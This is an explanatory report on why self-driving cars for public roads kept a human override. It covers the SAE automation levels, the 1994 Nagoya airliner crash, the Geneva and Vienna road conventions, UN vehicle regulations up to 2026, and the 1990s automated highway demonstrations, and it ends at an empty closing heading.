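# Why self-driving cars for public roads kept a human override, and where driverless vehicles were expected first

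## What a human override is and how settings differ

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates, brakes and watches the traffic. Engineers have planned such cars for decades, and for most of that time nearly every plan for public roads kept a driver on board who could take back control. Planners expected vehicles with nobody in charge on board to appear first in military operations, large factories and mines. This difference raises the question of what a driver is for on a highway if a machine can haul ore without one. Even where the highway is too hard for the machine, a driver who has not been watching the road may not do better.

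The expectation is dated now that driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A good explanation therefore has to cover why cars on public roads kept a driver for so long and why, in some places, they no longer have one.

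### The terms

A manual override lets a person take control from an automated system or switch it off. In this report, that system is an automated driving system. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines this as hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain places or conditions. The task includes steering, controlling speed and watching the surroundings, but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job.

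Every such system has operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain"), which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it can handle. When the system fails or leaves those conditions, either a person drives or the vehicle brings itself to a stop. Engineers call either response the fallback. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to a person, whichever of them starts it, and a takeover request is the system's warning that the person must resume driving.

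### Four things that "override" can mean

In constant supervision, a person watches the road as closely as if they were driving and corrects the machine without being prompted. This works only if the person notices the mistake, because the machine may not give a warning. Developers of self-driving cars employ safety drivers to do this in test vehicles.

With takeover on request, the person does not have to keep watch and can do something else until the warning comes, but must then take over in the time that remains. This shifts much of the burden to the engineers, who must build a system that detects its own problems early enough for the warning to be useful.

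An emergency stop is a button or radio signal that halts the vehicle without giving anyone control of the steering. The person who presses the button does not need to know how to drive or be on board. An emergency stop helps only where a stopped vehicle is safer than a moving one.

Remote assistance is easy to confuse with remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, while in remote driving that person steers and brakes. SAE International, the engineering association behind the standard vocabulary, does not count remote driving as automated driving, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection, whereas a vehicle that only waits for advice can tolerate a delay.

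A driverless vehicle can still have an override. Even one with no seat and no steering wheel can have an emergency stop and a remote assistant. Planners disagreed mainly about whether a person on board should be able to drive.

### Who acts when the system cannot

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). Most of the argument about overrides concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who acts when the system cannot.

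| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, all the time | The person, without waiting for a warning |
| 3 | The system | The person, when called |
| 4 | The system | The system |

SAE International's flow chart for designers gives the same result in two steps. A feature that needs a driver's supervision in normal operation is at most Level 2. A feature that needs no supervision but relies on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally is Level 3. A feature that relies on the driver for neither is Level 4, or Level 5 if its scope has no limits.

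People misread Level 3 most often. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, explains on his blog Safe Autonomy (2021) that a Level 3 driver has no duty to spot objects that a working system has missed. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of SAE's table of roles, the driver must instead respond to a request to take over or a relevant failure elsewhere in the vehicle, then decide whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A typical Level 3 feature drives in dense motorway traffic and hands control back when the jam clears, while a typical Level 4 feature runs a taxi service inside a mapped part of a city, and its passengers have no part in the fallback.

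The levels apply to a feature while it is in use and record the role its designers expect a person to play. ISO/SAE International specify that a driver who should be monitoring the road but isn't still has the role of driver. A level therefore doesn't show whether the person who is supposed to act will be awake or quick enough. For this reason, Koopman argues that a safe Level 2 car needs effective driver monitoring in addition to what the definition requires.

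The border between Levels 3 and 4 is also hard to draw. Suppose a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over, the driver does not respond, and the car stops in its lane. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), shows why it is awkward to say that the car has reached a minimal risk condition. If any stop a system can manage counts as minimal risk, then every system that can stop meets the test for Level 4, and Level 3 ceases to exist.

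Smith proposes distinguishing the condition that a system can attain from the condition that we should expect of it. We should expect it to stop outside the travel lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents this. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the system meets the expectation by stopping in the lane, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best that the system can do, but it has failed, because the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. It is unclear, for example, on which side a brake actuator falls. His distinction still seems right for both mechanical and legal purposes, because a vehicle with no driver can fall back only on its own ability to stop somewhere tolerable.

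### When person and machine disagree

In the cases so far, the person acts because the machine cannot. But a person may also act while the machine is still working. The vehicle then receives two sets of commands, and someone must have decided in advance which set it will follow.

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya in Japan. At about 1,000 feet the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off. One of the pilots then engaged the autopilot, which began flying the go-around. The first officer wanted to land and pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. Meanwhile, the autopilot tilted the horizontal stabilizer,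 a surface about three times as large, to raise the nose.

The stabilizer had reached its limit by the time the pilots disconnected the autopilot, and it stayed there. The captain did not know this when he took the controls. When he gave up the landing and thrust increased, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning came about 80 seconds after the lever was touched. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

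The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, indicates that the pilot's push on the column moved the elevator, but the autopilot cancelled its effect by moving the stabilizer, with no warning to alert the crew directly. This differs from the common short version of the story, in which the autopilot ignored the pilots. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a history of the crash by the US aviation regulator, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around. In those two modes, the pilot could override the elevator while the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer.

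The operating manual included a caution about this, but the commission judged the manual unclear and found that the crew did not sufficiently understand the override. It thought the captain may have believed he could keep overriding the autopilot, perhaps because of his earlier experience on the Boeing 747. That is quite plausible, since the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected by several means, at any altitude and in any mode. The board wanted the same on the Airbus, plus a signal whenever the stabilizer moved, and thought either measure would probably have prevented the accident.

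The rule was one of several causes. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including a late takeover by the captain and poor coordination between the pilots. It also noted three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which the stabilizer ended up out of position. In June 1993 Airbus had issued a modification that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot during a go-around as well, but Airbus labelled it "recommended", and the airline put it off. The NTSB objected that a push would disconnect even the modified autopilot only above 400 feet.

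Designers of cars face the same choice on a smaller scale. A light pull on the steering wheel might be a correction or a request to take back control. If the driver brakes, the steering could stay automatic or return to the driver too. SAE's table of roles requires a Level 2 system to disengage immediately when the driver requests it, which gives the driver priority but doesn't specify what counts as a request. Nagoya shows a harder problem, which is that a person who takes over gets the vehicle in whatever state the machine has left it.

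### What differs between settings

Six features of a setting bear on whether designers can leave the driver out.

- Who else is present. A public road brings together people whom nobody has trained or warned. The standard vocabulary defines "on-road" by exactly this: it covers publicly accessible roadways that serve all users, cyclists and pedestrians included, and extends to private campuses that admit the public. Access makes the difference, whoever owns the tarmac.
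- Who controls the site. On a closed site the owner decides who and what may enter and how they move. The owner can ban pedestrians from a lane, train everyone who works beside the vehicles, or rebuild a junction to suit the machine. No carmaker can do this to a city. Control is a separate matter from presence, since a factory floor may be crowded and still under one manager's orders.
- Speed and mass. The energy of a moving vehicle is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so the same vehicle carries 400 times as much energy at 100 kilometres an hour as at 5. Speed also lengthens the distance a vehicle needs to stop and shortens the time a person has to step in.
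- Whether stopping is safe. An aircraft on approach cannot stop at all. A car can, but in the fast lane at night it may cause the next crash. Where a halt is harmless, an emergency stop can do most of the work of a driver.
- Who accepts the risk. Workers and soldiers meet the vehicle under an employer's or a commander's rules, and a passenger chooses to get in. A pedestrian at a crossing has agreed to nothing. Responsibility belongs here too: the world federation of motoring clubs argues, in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that it should not pass to the user while the system is driving.
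- What the law requires. Road law long assumed a driver, and a legal duty can outlast the engineering reasons for it. The UN regulation of 2026 places demands on the manufacturer instead, including audited safety management and, as UN News (2026) reported, continuous monitoring of how the vehicles perform in use.

These features usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes it possible to do without a driver. A typical closed site has few strangers, low speeds, a workforce under instruction, and vehicles that can stop without causing harm. The informative cases are those with some of these features but not others, such as a very heavy vehicle on a closed site, an army vehicle on ground that nobody controls, or a driverless taxi among pedestrians who never agreed to it.

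## The road treaties and vehicle rules that required a driver

Legal requirements are the easiest of these six features to trace, because every change has a text and a date. Two UN forums in Geneva oversee the international rules. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety handles the road traffic conventions, which commit governments to common rules for people on the road. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations handles the technical rules, which set out what a manufacturer must build before it can sell a car. Both sets of rules were written for vehicles with a driver, and governments have spent the past decade amending them.

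### The Geneva Convention and Smith's reading of it

Governments drew up the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic in 1949 to make it easier to drive across borders. The United States, Japan, Canada, India and Australia belong to it. Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals. Article 10 requires drivers to control their speed and drive in a reasonable and prudent manner. The reference to animals in Article 8 suggests that the drafters had unattended carts and straying cattle in mind, and they were almost certainly not considering computer drivers.

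In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2012), Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who later proposed the test for minimal risk conditions described above, asked what these clauses mean for self-driving cars. He started from the principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so he looked for a prohibition in the Geneva Convention, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of the fifty states.

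Smith's argument about the convention depends on the words "able to control", because a person can be able to control a car without doing so. He reasoned that someone in the car who can intervene while the computer steers is probably able to control it in the treaty's sense. The state codes were harder to reconcile with automated driving because they presuppose a licensed human who exercises judgement, and New York's required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. He concluded that these codes probably did not prohibit automated driving but might complicate it.

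This defence of the self-driving car relies on the manual override, so it works well for a car with somebody at the steering wheel and much less well for an empty one. A manufacturer that followed Smith's reasoning had a legal motive to keep the controls, whatever its engineers thought of them. The reasoning also leaves open how quickly the person must be able to act. Someone absorbed in a film has the same steering wheel as someone watching the road, but it is far from obvious that both are "at all times" able to control the car.

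### The stricter wording of the Vienna Convention

That difficulty is greater under the later treaty, the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which was concluded in Vienna and took effect in 1977. It has almost the same two clauses. Article 8(1) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 8(5) requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. But it defines a driver as "any person who drives" a vehicle or guides animals on a road, which makes it hard to count software as a driver.

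Article 13(1) is more demanding, requiring drivers to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise proper care and are always in a position to perform the required manoeuvres. Smith's distinction between having an ability and using it is harder to apply here. A person who needs ten seconds to put down a book and look up could eventually take control, but is not in a position to brake for a child who runs into the road. A later paragraph of Article 8 also requires drivers to minimise any activity other than driving, which would seem to rule out reading.

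The United Nations' official record of the treaty's status, *Convention on Road Traffic*, lists 91 parties, including Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, Russia and Brazil. The United Kingdom signed in 1968 but ratified only in 2018. The United States, Japan, China, India, Canada and Australia are not on the list. The Vienna Convention replaces the Geneva one between states that have joined both.

Both treaties bind governments and do not directly govern motorists or carmakers. The Vienna Convention requires each government to keep its traffic rules consistent "in substance" with the convention's. A driverless car on a German road would therefore have broken German law, which Germany had promised to keep consistent with the treaty. Governments can also opt out of particular clauses. Norway, for example, ratified with a reservation that frees it from Article 8(5).

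### What Regulation 79 refused to approve

A car that satisfies the traffic rules may still be impossible to sell. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply a UN agreement of 1958, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of vehicle, which the other parties to the agreement then recognise. UN Regulation 79 covers steering. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) issued the version current in April 2005, which the European Union printed as UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008). Its introduction is unusually frank about automation.

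Regulators had traditionally required a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In this version of the rules, they dropped that requirement and allowed electronics to carry the driver's commands, but they did not allow commands from outside the car.

Regulation 79 used the term "autonomous steering system" for a system that makes a vehicle follow or change its path in response to signals from outside the vehicle, such as those from roadside beacons or active devices in the road surface. According to the regulation's introduction, such a system does not require a driver to be present. The term is confusing today because "autonomous" now suggests a car that relies on its own sensors.

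UNECE refused general approval for two reasons. It was concerned about who would be responsible for the primary control of the vehicle. If a faulty beacon steered a car into a ditch, the driver, the carmaker and the road authority could each blame the others. There were also no internationally agreed protocols for sending the data, so a car built to follow one country's beacons might be unable to follow its neighbour's. These reasons did not include a finding that the machine would steer badly.

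The regulation did allow driver assistance, provided the driver stayed in primary control at all times. It covered continuous help, such as keeping the car in its lane or guiding a bus to its stop, and brief corrections, such as steering the car back from the edge of its lane. These systems could use painted lines and other passive road features as guides. The driver had to be able to override the assistance by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object. Continuous automatic steering also had to switch off above 10 kilometres an hour, plus a tolerance, though later amendments relaxed this limit.

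A car that steers by its own cameras with nobody in charge fits neither definition. Driver assistance requires a driver in primary control, and an "autonomous steering system" requires signals from outside the car. The drafters expected driverless steering to come from equipment in the road, and they had no category for the kind of self-driving car that engineers later built.

### The 2016 amendment and its two routes

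By the 2010s, ordinary cars could brake and steer by themselves for short periods, and it was unclear whether this fit with a driver's duty to be in control. In September 2014, governments proposed a new paragraph for the Vienna Convention. It took effect on 23 March 2016 as Article 8(5*bis*).

The paragraph covers vehicle systems that "influence the way vehicles are driven". Such a system counts as compatible with Articles 8(5) and 13(1) if it meets the conditions for construction, fitting and use in international legal instruments on vehicles, which in practice means the UN regulations. A system that does not meet those conditions still counts as compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off.

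The amendment permitted automated driving systems that either satisfied the UN technical rules or let the driver override them. The convention therefore required an override only for systems that did not satisfy those rules, including new systems for which regulators had not yet written any. People often leave out the first option and summarise the amendment as permission for automated driving as long as the driver can override it.

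In 2016 the difference was small in practice. The UN technical rule for steering, Regulation 79, required an override, so manufacturers had to include one whether they took the approval route or the alternative. But after the amendment, the technical forum could relax the demand for an override by writing a new regulation, without reopening the treaty. It did so for Level 3 cars in UN Regulation 157, which a later section covers.

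The amendment left Article 8(1) unchanged. It dealt with how much control a driver must have but made no provision for vehicles without a driver. UNECE's explanatory note to the next amendment treats the two matters separately, excluding systems of the kind described in Article 8(5*bis*) from the new rule.

### Article 34*bis* and the border

The next amendment addressed the driver requirement itself. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland sponsored it, and UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) gives its text and their explanation. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022.

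Article 34*bis* leaves in place the Article 8(1) requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, but uses a legal fiction to treat it as satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system. The definition of such a system is close to the one in the engineering standard. A vehicle that has such a system but is not using it still needs a driver.

The system must also comply with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and the country's legislation on operation. A government can therefore add its own requirements, such as a remote supervisor or a limit to certain streets. The article itself does not require a person on board or an override.

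The last sentence limits the effect to the territory of the state whose rules apply. If Belgium permits a driverless van, France does not have to admit it. The sponsors included this limit so that no party would have to accept such vehicles or take action against them. The provision is odd because the convention is meant to let vehicles cross borders, and elsewhere it obliges each party to admit foreign vehicles and drivers that meet the common conditions. The governments gave up that reciprocity for driverless vehicles in order to reach an agreement at all.

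The article also leaves some questions to national law. The convention places many duties on drivers, such as giving way and taking extra care near children. Treating the driver requirement as satisfied does not decide who is responsible when the vehicle fails to perform one of these duties.

### The rules of 2026

After the treaty was amended, the vehicle regulations were the remaining obstacle for countries in the 1958 agreement. In March 2026 the World Forum adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 79, which had once excluded driverless steering from its scope. The amendments are meant to let authorities approve vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks the forum's documents. Amendments under the 1958 agreement are subject to a six-month objection period, so these could not take effect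 before September 2026.

On 24 June the forum then adopted the global rules mentioned at the start of this report. They come as two nearly identical texts because the main car markets belong to different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations that day so that they remain usable for automated vehicles, including those without driver controls, UN News reported.

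The two texts take effect in different ways. United Nations (2026), the formal notice to the parties, is dated 30 July and describes Regulation 185 as a draft. The regulation becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. This suggests a date at the end of January 2027, which agrees with the January date that a UN official gave to the news agency AFP. UN News had expected entry into force within roughly a month of the June vote, but the six-month objection period rules that out.

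The Global Technical Regulation was established by a vote on 24 June but does not yet bind any manufacturer. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted in favour, including the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each party is now expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator. A party that finds it cannot adopt the text explains why to the forum in writing. There is no common date by which cars must comply.

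Both texts require the machine to meet the standard of a competent human driver, and both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and evidence than on pass-or-fail tests. They distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who must drive when called on, from features that do not, which is essentially the line between Levels 3 and 4. A guidance proposal from SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), states that having a fallback user does not justify giving the vehicle a weaker fallback. With or without a fallback user, a vehicle that leaves its operating conditions must aim to stop in a safe place.

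Where a person may take over, the regulation requires the vehicle to keep presenting the information that the user needs to resume driving. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests using ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour. The regulation also defines when a user is "suitably engaged", with criteria including contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The guidance divides this area into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the side windows.

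In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to these provisions (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They pointed out that readers could take the current wording to mean that the system must begin to deactivate whenever the user asks. For features without a fallback user, they want deactivation to begin only if the system can establish that the person asking is available to drive.

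The rest of their proposal describes a gradual transfer:

- The system keeps safe control until the procedure is complete and reduces its own action as the person takes over. It may increase that action again if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely.
- Films and other activities that the vehicle offers only during automated driving stop as soon as the procedure begins.
- If the available time runs out and the user is still not suitably engaged, the system ends the procedure and brings the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the system may carry on driving instead.

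These are requests for amendments, and the forum may reject them. They differ greatly from the 2005 version of Regulation 79, which let the driver override the assistance at any time by a deliberate action. Under the requested amendments, the system would check whether the person is fit to take over and could block the takeover. The case for this is strong if the person has been asleep, but weaker if the person has seen a hazard that the system has missed, because the checks would delay the override when it is most useful.

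A gradual transfer is an improvement because the person no longer receives the vehicle all at once in an unfamiliar state. But it also brings back a problem from the Nagoya crash, because for a few seconds the person and the system both act on the controls, and the person has to understand which has priority. The working group on these rules has a mandate for three more years and plans to open its next phase in The Hague in December. Its programme includes deactivation and remote assistance.

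### Whether the law kept the driver in the car

The treaties are only weak evidence that designers kept the override because the law required it. The treaties' drafters wrote the driver clauses before anyone had a practical self-driving car to sell, and they assumed, correctly at the time, that a vehicle without a driver was out of control.

The United States offers better evidence. The amendments of 2016 and 2022 changed only the Vienna Convention, so the United States is still obliged under the Geneva Convention to require that every vehicle have a driver. That obligation did not stop companies from operating driverless taxis there once they had a vehicle they were willing to run without a driver. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private fleets in the United States and China, neither of which belongs to the Vienna Convention, together reached 8,000 vehicles in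 2025, across more than two dozen major cities.

Vehicle approval rules had more force than the treaties. In 2010, a European manufacturer could not have obtained ordinary approval for the steering of a car without manual controls, however good the software was. The 2016 amendment added a milder incentive to keep an override, because an off switch was the simplest way to make a new system comply with the convention. Such rules can preserve a design after the original reasons for it have weakened. They may also explain part of the difference between Europe and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

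Even so, the regulators who gave the reasons in Regulation 79 shared the engineers' doubts. In 2005, neither they nor the carmakers knew who would be responsible for a car without a driver. Most plausibly, the law first recorded a common assumption and later slowed its revision, more in some countries than in others. Article 34*bis* might have tested this more cleanly, since from July 2022 it let the Vienna states admit driverless cars without breaching the treaty. But the common technical rules arrive only in 2027, so missing rules, immature technology or both could explain why states have made only modest use of that freedom so far.

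### Why private sites were different

The conventions applied much less to mines and factories. The Vienna Convention defines a road as the surface of any way or street "open to public traffic", a driver as someone who drives on a road, and a motor vehicle as one normally used to carry people or goods by road. A haul truck used only inside a fenced pit falls outside these definitions. Regulation 79 is similarly limited to steering systems for vehicles used on the road.

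The treaties did not cover closed sites because governments wrote them to help motorists driving abroad know what to expect from strangers on the road, and a closed site has no such strangers. National mining and workplace safety laws still apply there, but an owner could remove the driver without waiting for governments to amend the treaties.

Like the engineering standard, the convention defines a road by public access rather than ownership, so a private road that anyone may use can count as a road. A driverless truck that has to cross a public highway between a mine's pit and its processing plant needs a driver during the crossing, unless the law allows it to cross without one.

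## The automated highway projects of the 1990s

In the 1990s, automated research cars could use public roads despite laws requiring a driver, because a person sat at the controls. European and American engineers tested them in ordinary traffic, with that person ready to take over. The US government also backed a second approach, in which automated cars would have their own lanes, so that drivers would not need to watch the road or do anything else until the exit.

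### Research cars in ordinary traffic

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, developed cars that steered by camera. He worked with Daimler-Benz in Prometheus, a European research programme led by the car industry. Dickmanns writes in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015) that the industry's senior managers accepted autonomous driving as an official goal only in 1991. That year, a seven-ton van near Turin kept its lane and followed a car at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

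Dickmanns's own van reached public roads in 1992. It needed no permit from the civil authorities because it had a military number plate. The officer who licensed military vehicles agreed to the tests after following the work for six years. He valued the safety crew's care, and nobody could run such a test alone.

In the autumn of 1994, two Mercedes saloons named VITA2 and VaMP carried guests in normal traffic on motorways around Paris. They drove well over 1,000 kilometres, at speeds up to the French limit of 130 kilometres an hour. To change lanes, the system checked that the next lane was free and signalled a request. The car moved over only after the safety driver had looked for himself and switched on the indicator to show consent. On one run, VaMP had started to pull out from behind a bus when the bus pulled out too. VaMP eased off the throttle, followed the bus into the middle lane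 and requested a second lane change to pass it. According to Dickmanns, such manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

In 1995 VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, covering more than 1,600 kilometres automatically. The system needed no human support for about 95 percent of the distance attempted. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 kilometres, and four others exceeded 100, according to Dickmanns's web page *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. On average, the system was reset about every 9 kilometres. It performed more than half of these resets itself, so human interventions were probably more than 18 kilometres apart on average, or about ten minutes at 110 kilometres an hour. Popular accounts often mistakenly give the distance between human interventions as 9 kilometres.

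Roadworks caused many of the interruptions. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow and leave the white lines in place, and VaMP's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two colours. The system failed, and failed again after a reset, so the safety driver had to drive to the end of the roadworks.

The car depended on the safety driver more than the 95 percent figure suggests, because he partly made up for missing sensors even while the computer was driving. The 1995 version did not monitor the road behind it, so he had to start each of its more than 400 lane changes. On an empty stretch of autobahn, where VaMP reached about 180 kilometres an hour, he also had to watch for distant obstacles. Dickmanns wanted the next system to see 250 to 300 metres ahead, a distance the car would cover in only five or six seconds at that speed.

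The American drive of the same year was less automated. In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, whose vehicle research had military funding, sent its Navlab 5 minivan to San Diego with the researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem on board. The minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98 percent (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015), but the two men worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to the institute's *Navlab 5*.

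The 98 percent covers steering alone, so it is not a better result than VaMP's 95. It also does not measure how often the driver had to intervene. Fifty separate miles of manual steering would produce the same percentage as a single fifty-mile stretch, but the driver would have to take over fifty times instead of once.

### The American plan for automated lanes

In 1991 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle. The law set 1997 as the target date for opening a fully automated road, or at least a test track. The department took this to require a public demonstration, and set its own larger goal of choosing a preferred system and testing a prototype by 2002. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an outside assessment that the department requested, describes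 what followed.

The National Automated Highway System Consortium started work in October 1994. Its nine core members included General Motors, Lockheed Martin, California's transport department, Carnegie Mellon, and PATH, a research programme led by the University of California at Berkeley. The federal government planned to pay up to 80 percent of the cost, averaging about $20 million a year for seven years.

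Congestion was a major reason for considering special lanes. A lane of human drivers carries at most about 2,200 vehicles an hour. In the consortium's computer models, platoons carried 2,300 to 11,000. Platoons are strings of automated cars travelling in a reserved lane, with gaps too short for human drivers to manage. Automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic offered little extra capacity because they had to keep ordinary distances.

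An automated lane also needed a way to keep out unfit cars. In preliminary studies in 1993 and 1994, engineers concluded that vehicles might have to pass a check-in test while moving, and that the system should keep monitoring them afterwards. The lane might need barriers to keep out obstacles and cars without the necessary equipment.

When a car left the automated lane, a step called "check-out", its driver had to be ready to take over. The studies concluded that drivers should have to take some action to show they were ready, rather than simply receive the controls. Delco Electronics examined tasks that might prove a driver's readiness, and also proposed checking the vehicle functions needed for manual driving. Raytheon also emphasized readiness tests. Requiring drivers to show they are ready closely resembles the procedure that several governments proposed for the UN rules in October 2026.

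A planned exit left far more time for all this than an emergency would. In the Federal Highway Administration's simulator study, *Human Factors in the Automated Highway System*, drivers received a warning 60 seconds before their exit.

### Whether the driver should be able to intervene

The engineers disagreed about what a driver should be able to do between check-in and check-out. Calspan, another contractor, envisaged drivers who could override the system to retake manual control and would also have a "panic button". One conclusion from the preliminary studies was that drivers must not relax completely, because a system that made up for total inattention would be expensive. This was hard to reconcile with the official vision of "hands-off, feet-off" driving.

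*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes how the consortium's two university teams took opposite approaches to driver override. Carnegie Mellon treated automation like cruise control, which the driver could engage, disengage and override. PATH's concept locked the driver out. A driver who wanted control would have to request it and wait until the car had left both the platoon and the automated lane.

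PATH's case rests on the size of the gap. In its 1997 demonstration, the cars kept 6.5 metres apart at all speeds up to full highway speed, according to California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*. At 60 miles an hour, or 26.8 metres a second, a car covers that distance in

6.5 ÷ 26.8 ≈ 0.24 seconds.

This is the longest the following car can wait before braking and still avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes to a stop and both brake equally hard, not the time until a crash. The following car continues at full speed during the delay, so the gap must be at least as long as the distance it covers in that time. A driver typically takes around a second to start braking, and longer when surprised. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, and the driver behind starts one second late, the cars collide about 1.3 seconds after the first one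 began to brake, with a speed difference of 8 metres a second, or 29 kilometres an hour.

The automated cars could hold the gap because each received the speed and acceleration of the car in front and of the lead car by radio, so it could respond before the distance shrank. Each car also measured the distance to the car in front by radar, and its controller updated the throttle and brakes 50 times a second.

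An override could therefore add danger even if the driver was alert and had good reason to use it. The driver would take over with a gap too small to maintain by hand. A driver who braked hard in fright would also create an emergency for the cars behind, which might not be able to brake as hard. The system had to widen the gap before manual control was safe, and that took time. As at Nagoya, the danger came partly from the state of the vehicle when the human took over.

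PATH also argued that close spacing made failures less violent, because two cars a short distance apart cannot differ much in speed by the time they touch. This is right, but it depends heavily on the distance. If the car ahead brakes at the same 8 metres per second squared and the car behind does not brake at all, the speed difference at impact is √(2 × 8 × *g*), where *g* is the gap in metres, as long as the front car is still moving. A gap of 1 metre gives 4 metres a second. The demonstration's gap gives about 10, or 37 kilometres an hour, which is not a mild impact. At 50 metres, the front car has already stopped and the other hits it at full speed. The argument therefore suits the gaps of less than 2 metres that PATH hoped to reach later better than it suits the demonstration.

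The lockout also did not cover every failure. If the radio failed, the demonstration cars widened some gaps to as much as 15 metres, which still allowed only 0.56 seconds at 60 miles an hour. But if an actuator failed (one of the motors that work the steering, throttle or brakes), the system told the driver to intervene. California PATH described this as rare, but it made a person the fallback in a situation where the reasoning behind the design had ruled a person out.

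### The San Diego demonstration

From 7 to 10 August 1997, the consortium showed both approaches on 12 kilometres of Interstate 15 near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from other traffic. Twenty-one automated vehicles covered 4,468 miles during the event and gave rides to 1,350 people on the highway.

PATH ran eight Buicks in a platoon, steering by magnets buried in the road a little over a metre apart. While cruising, the cars kept 6.5 metres apart, to within 10 centimetres. On each run the second car sent a request to leave, the platoon made room, and the car changed lanes and later rejoined at the back. PATH calculated that eight-car platoons with 60 metres between them could carry about 5,700 vehicles an hour at 65 miles an hour. Each platoon and the space behind it would take up roughly 146 metres (eight cars of about 5 metres, seven gaps of 6.5 metres and one of 60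 metres) and pass a fixed point in five seconds. PATH then subtracted a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which left about 4,300 vehicles an hour.

Carnegie Mellon showed two cars and two city buses that drove themselves, plus a minivan with partial automation. They used cameras and radar to find the road and avoid obstacles, and one car steered around a plastic construction barrel and radioed its position to the vehicles behind. The automated cars followed each other at a gap of 1.5 seconds, about 37 metres at 55 miles an hour. The gap was six times the platoon's and long enough for an attentive driver to brake in time. The steering motors were made weak so that the safety driver could overpower them, and an independent circuit could cut power to all the actuators as a kind of emergency stop.

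The platoon demonstration showed that computers could hold gaps that people could not, but it did not test the whole highway system. The lanes had no intermediate ramps, so the platoon started and stopped as a unit and no traffic had to merge into it. PATH did not demonstrate obstacle detection either. Its concept relied on inspecting vehicle loads and building barriers to keep obstacles out of the lane.

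### Why the programme ended

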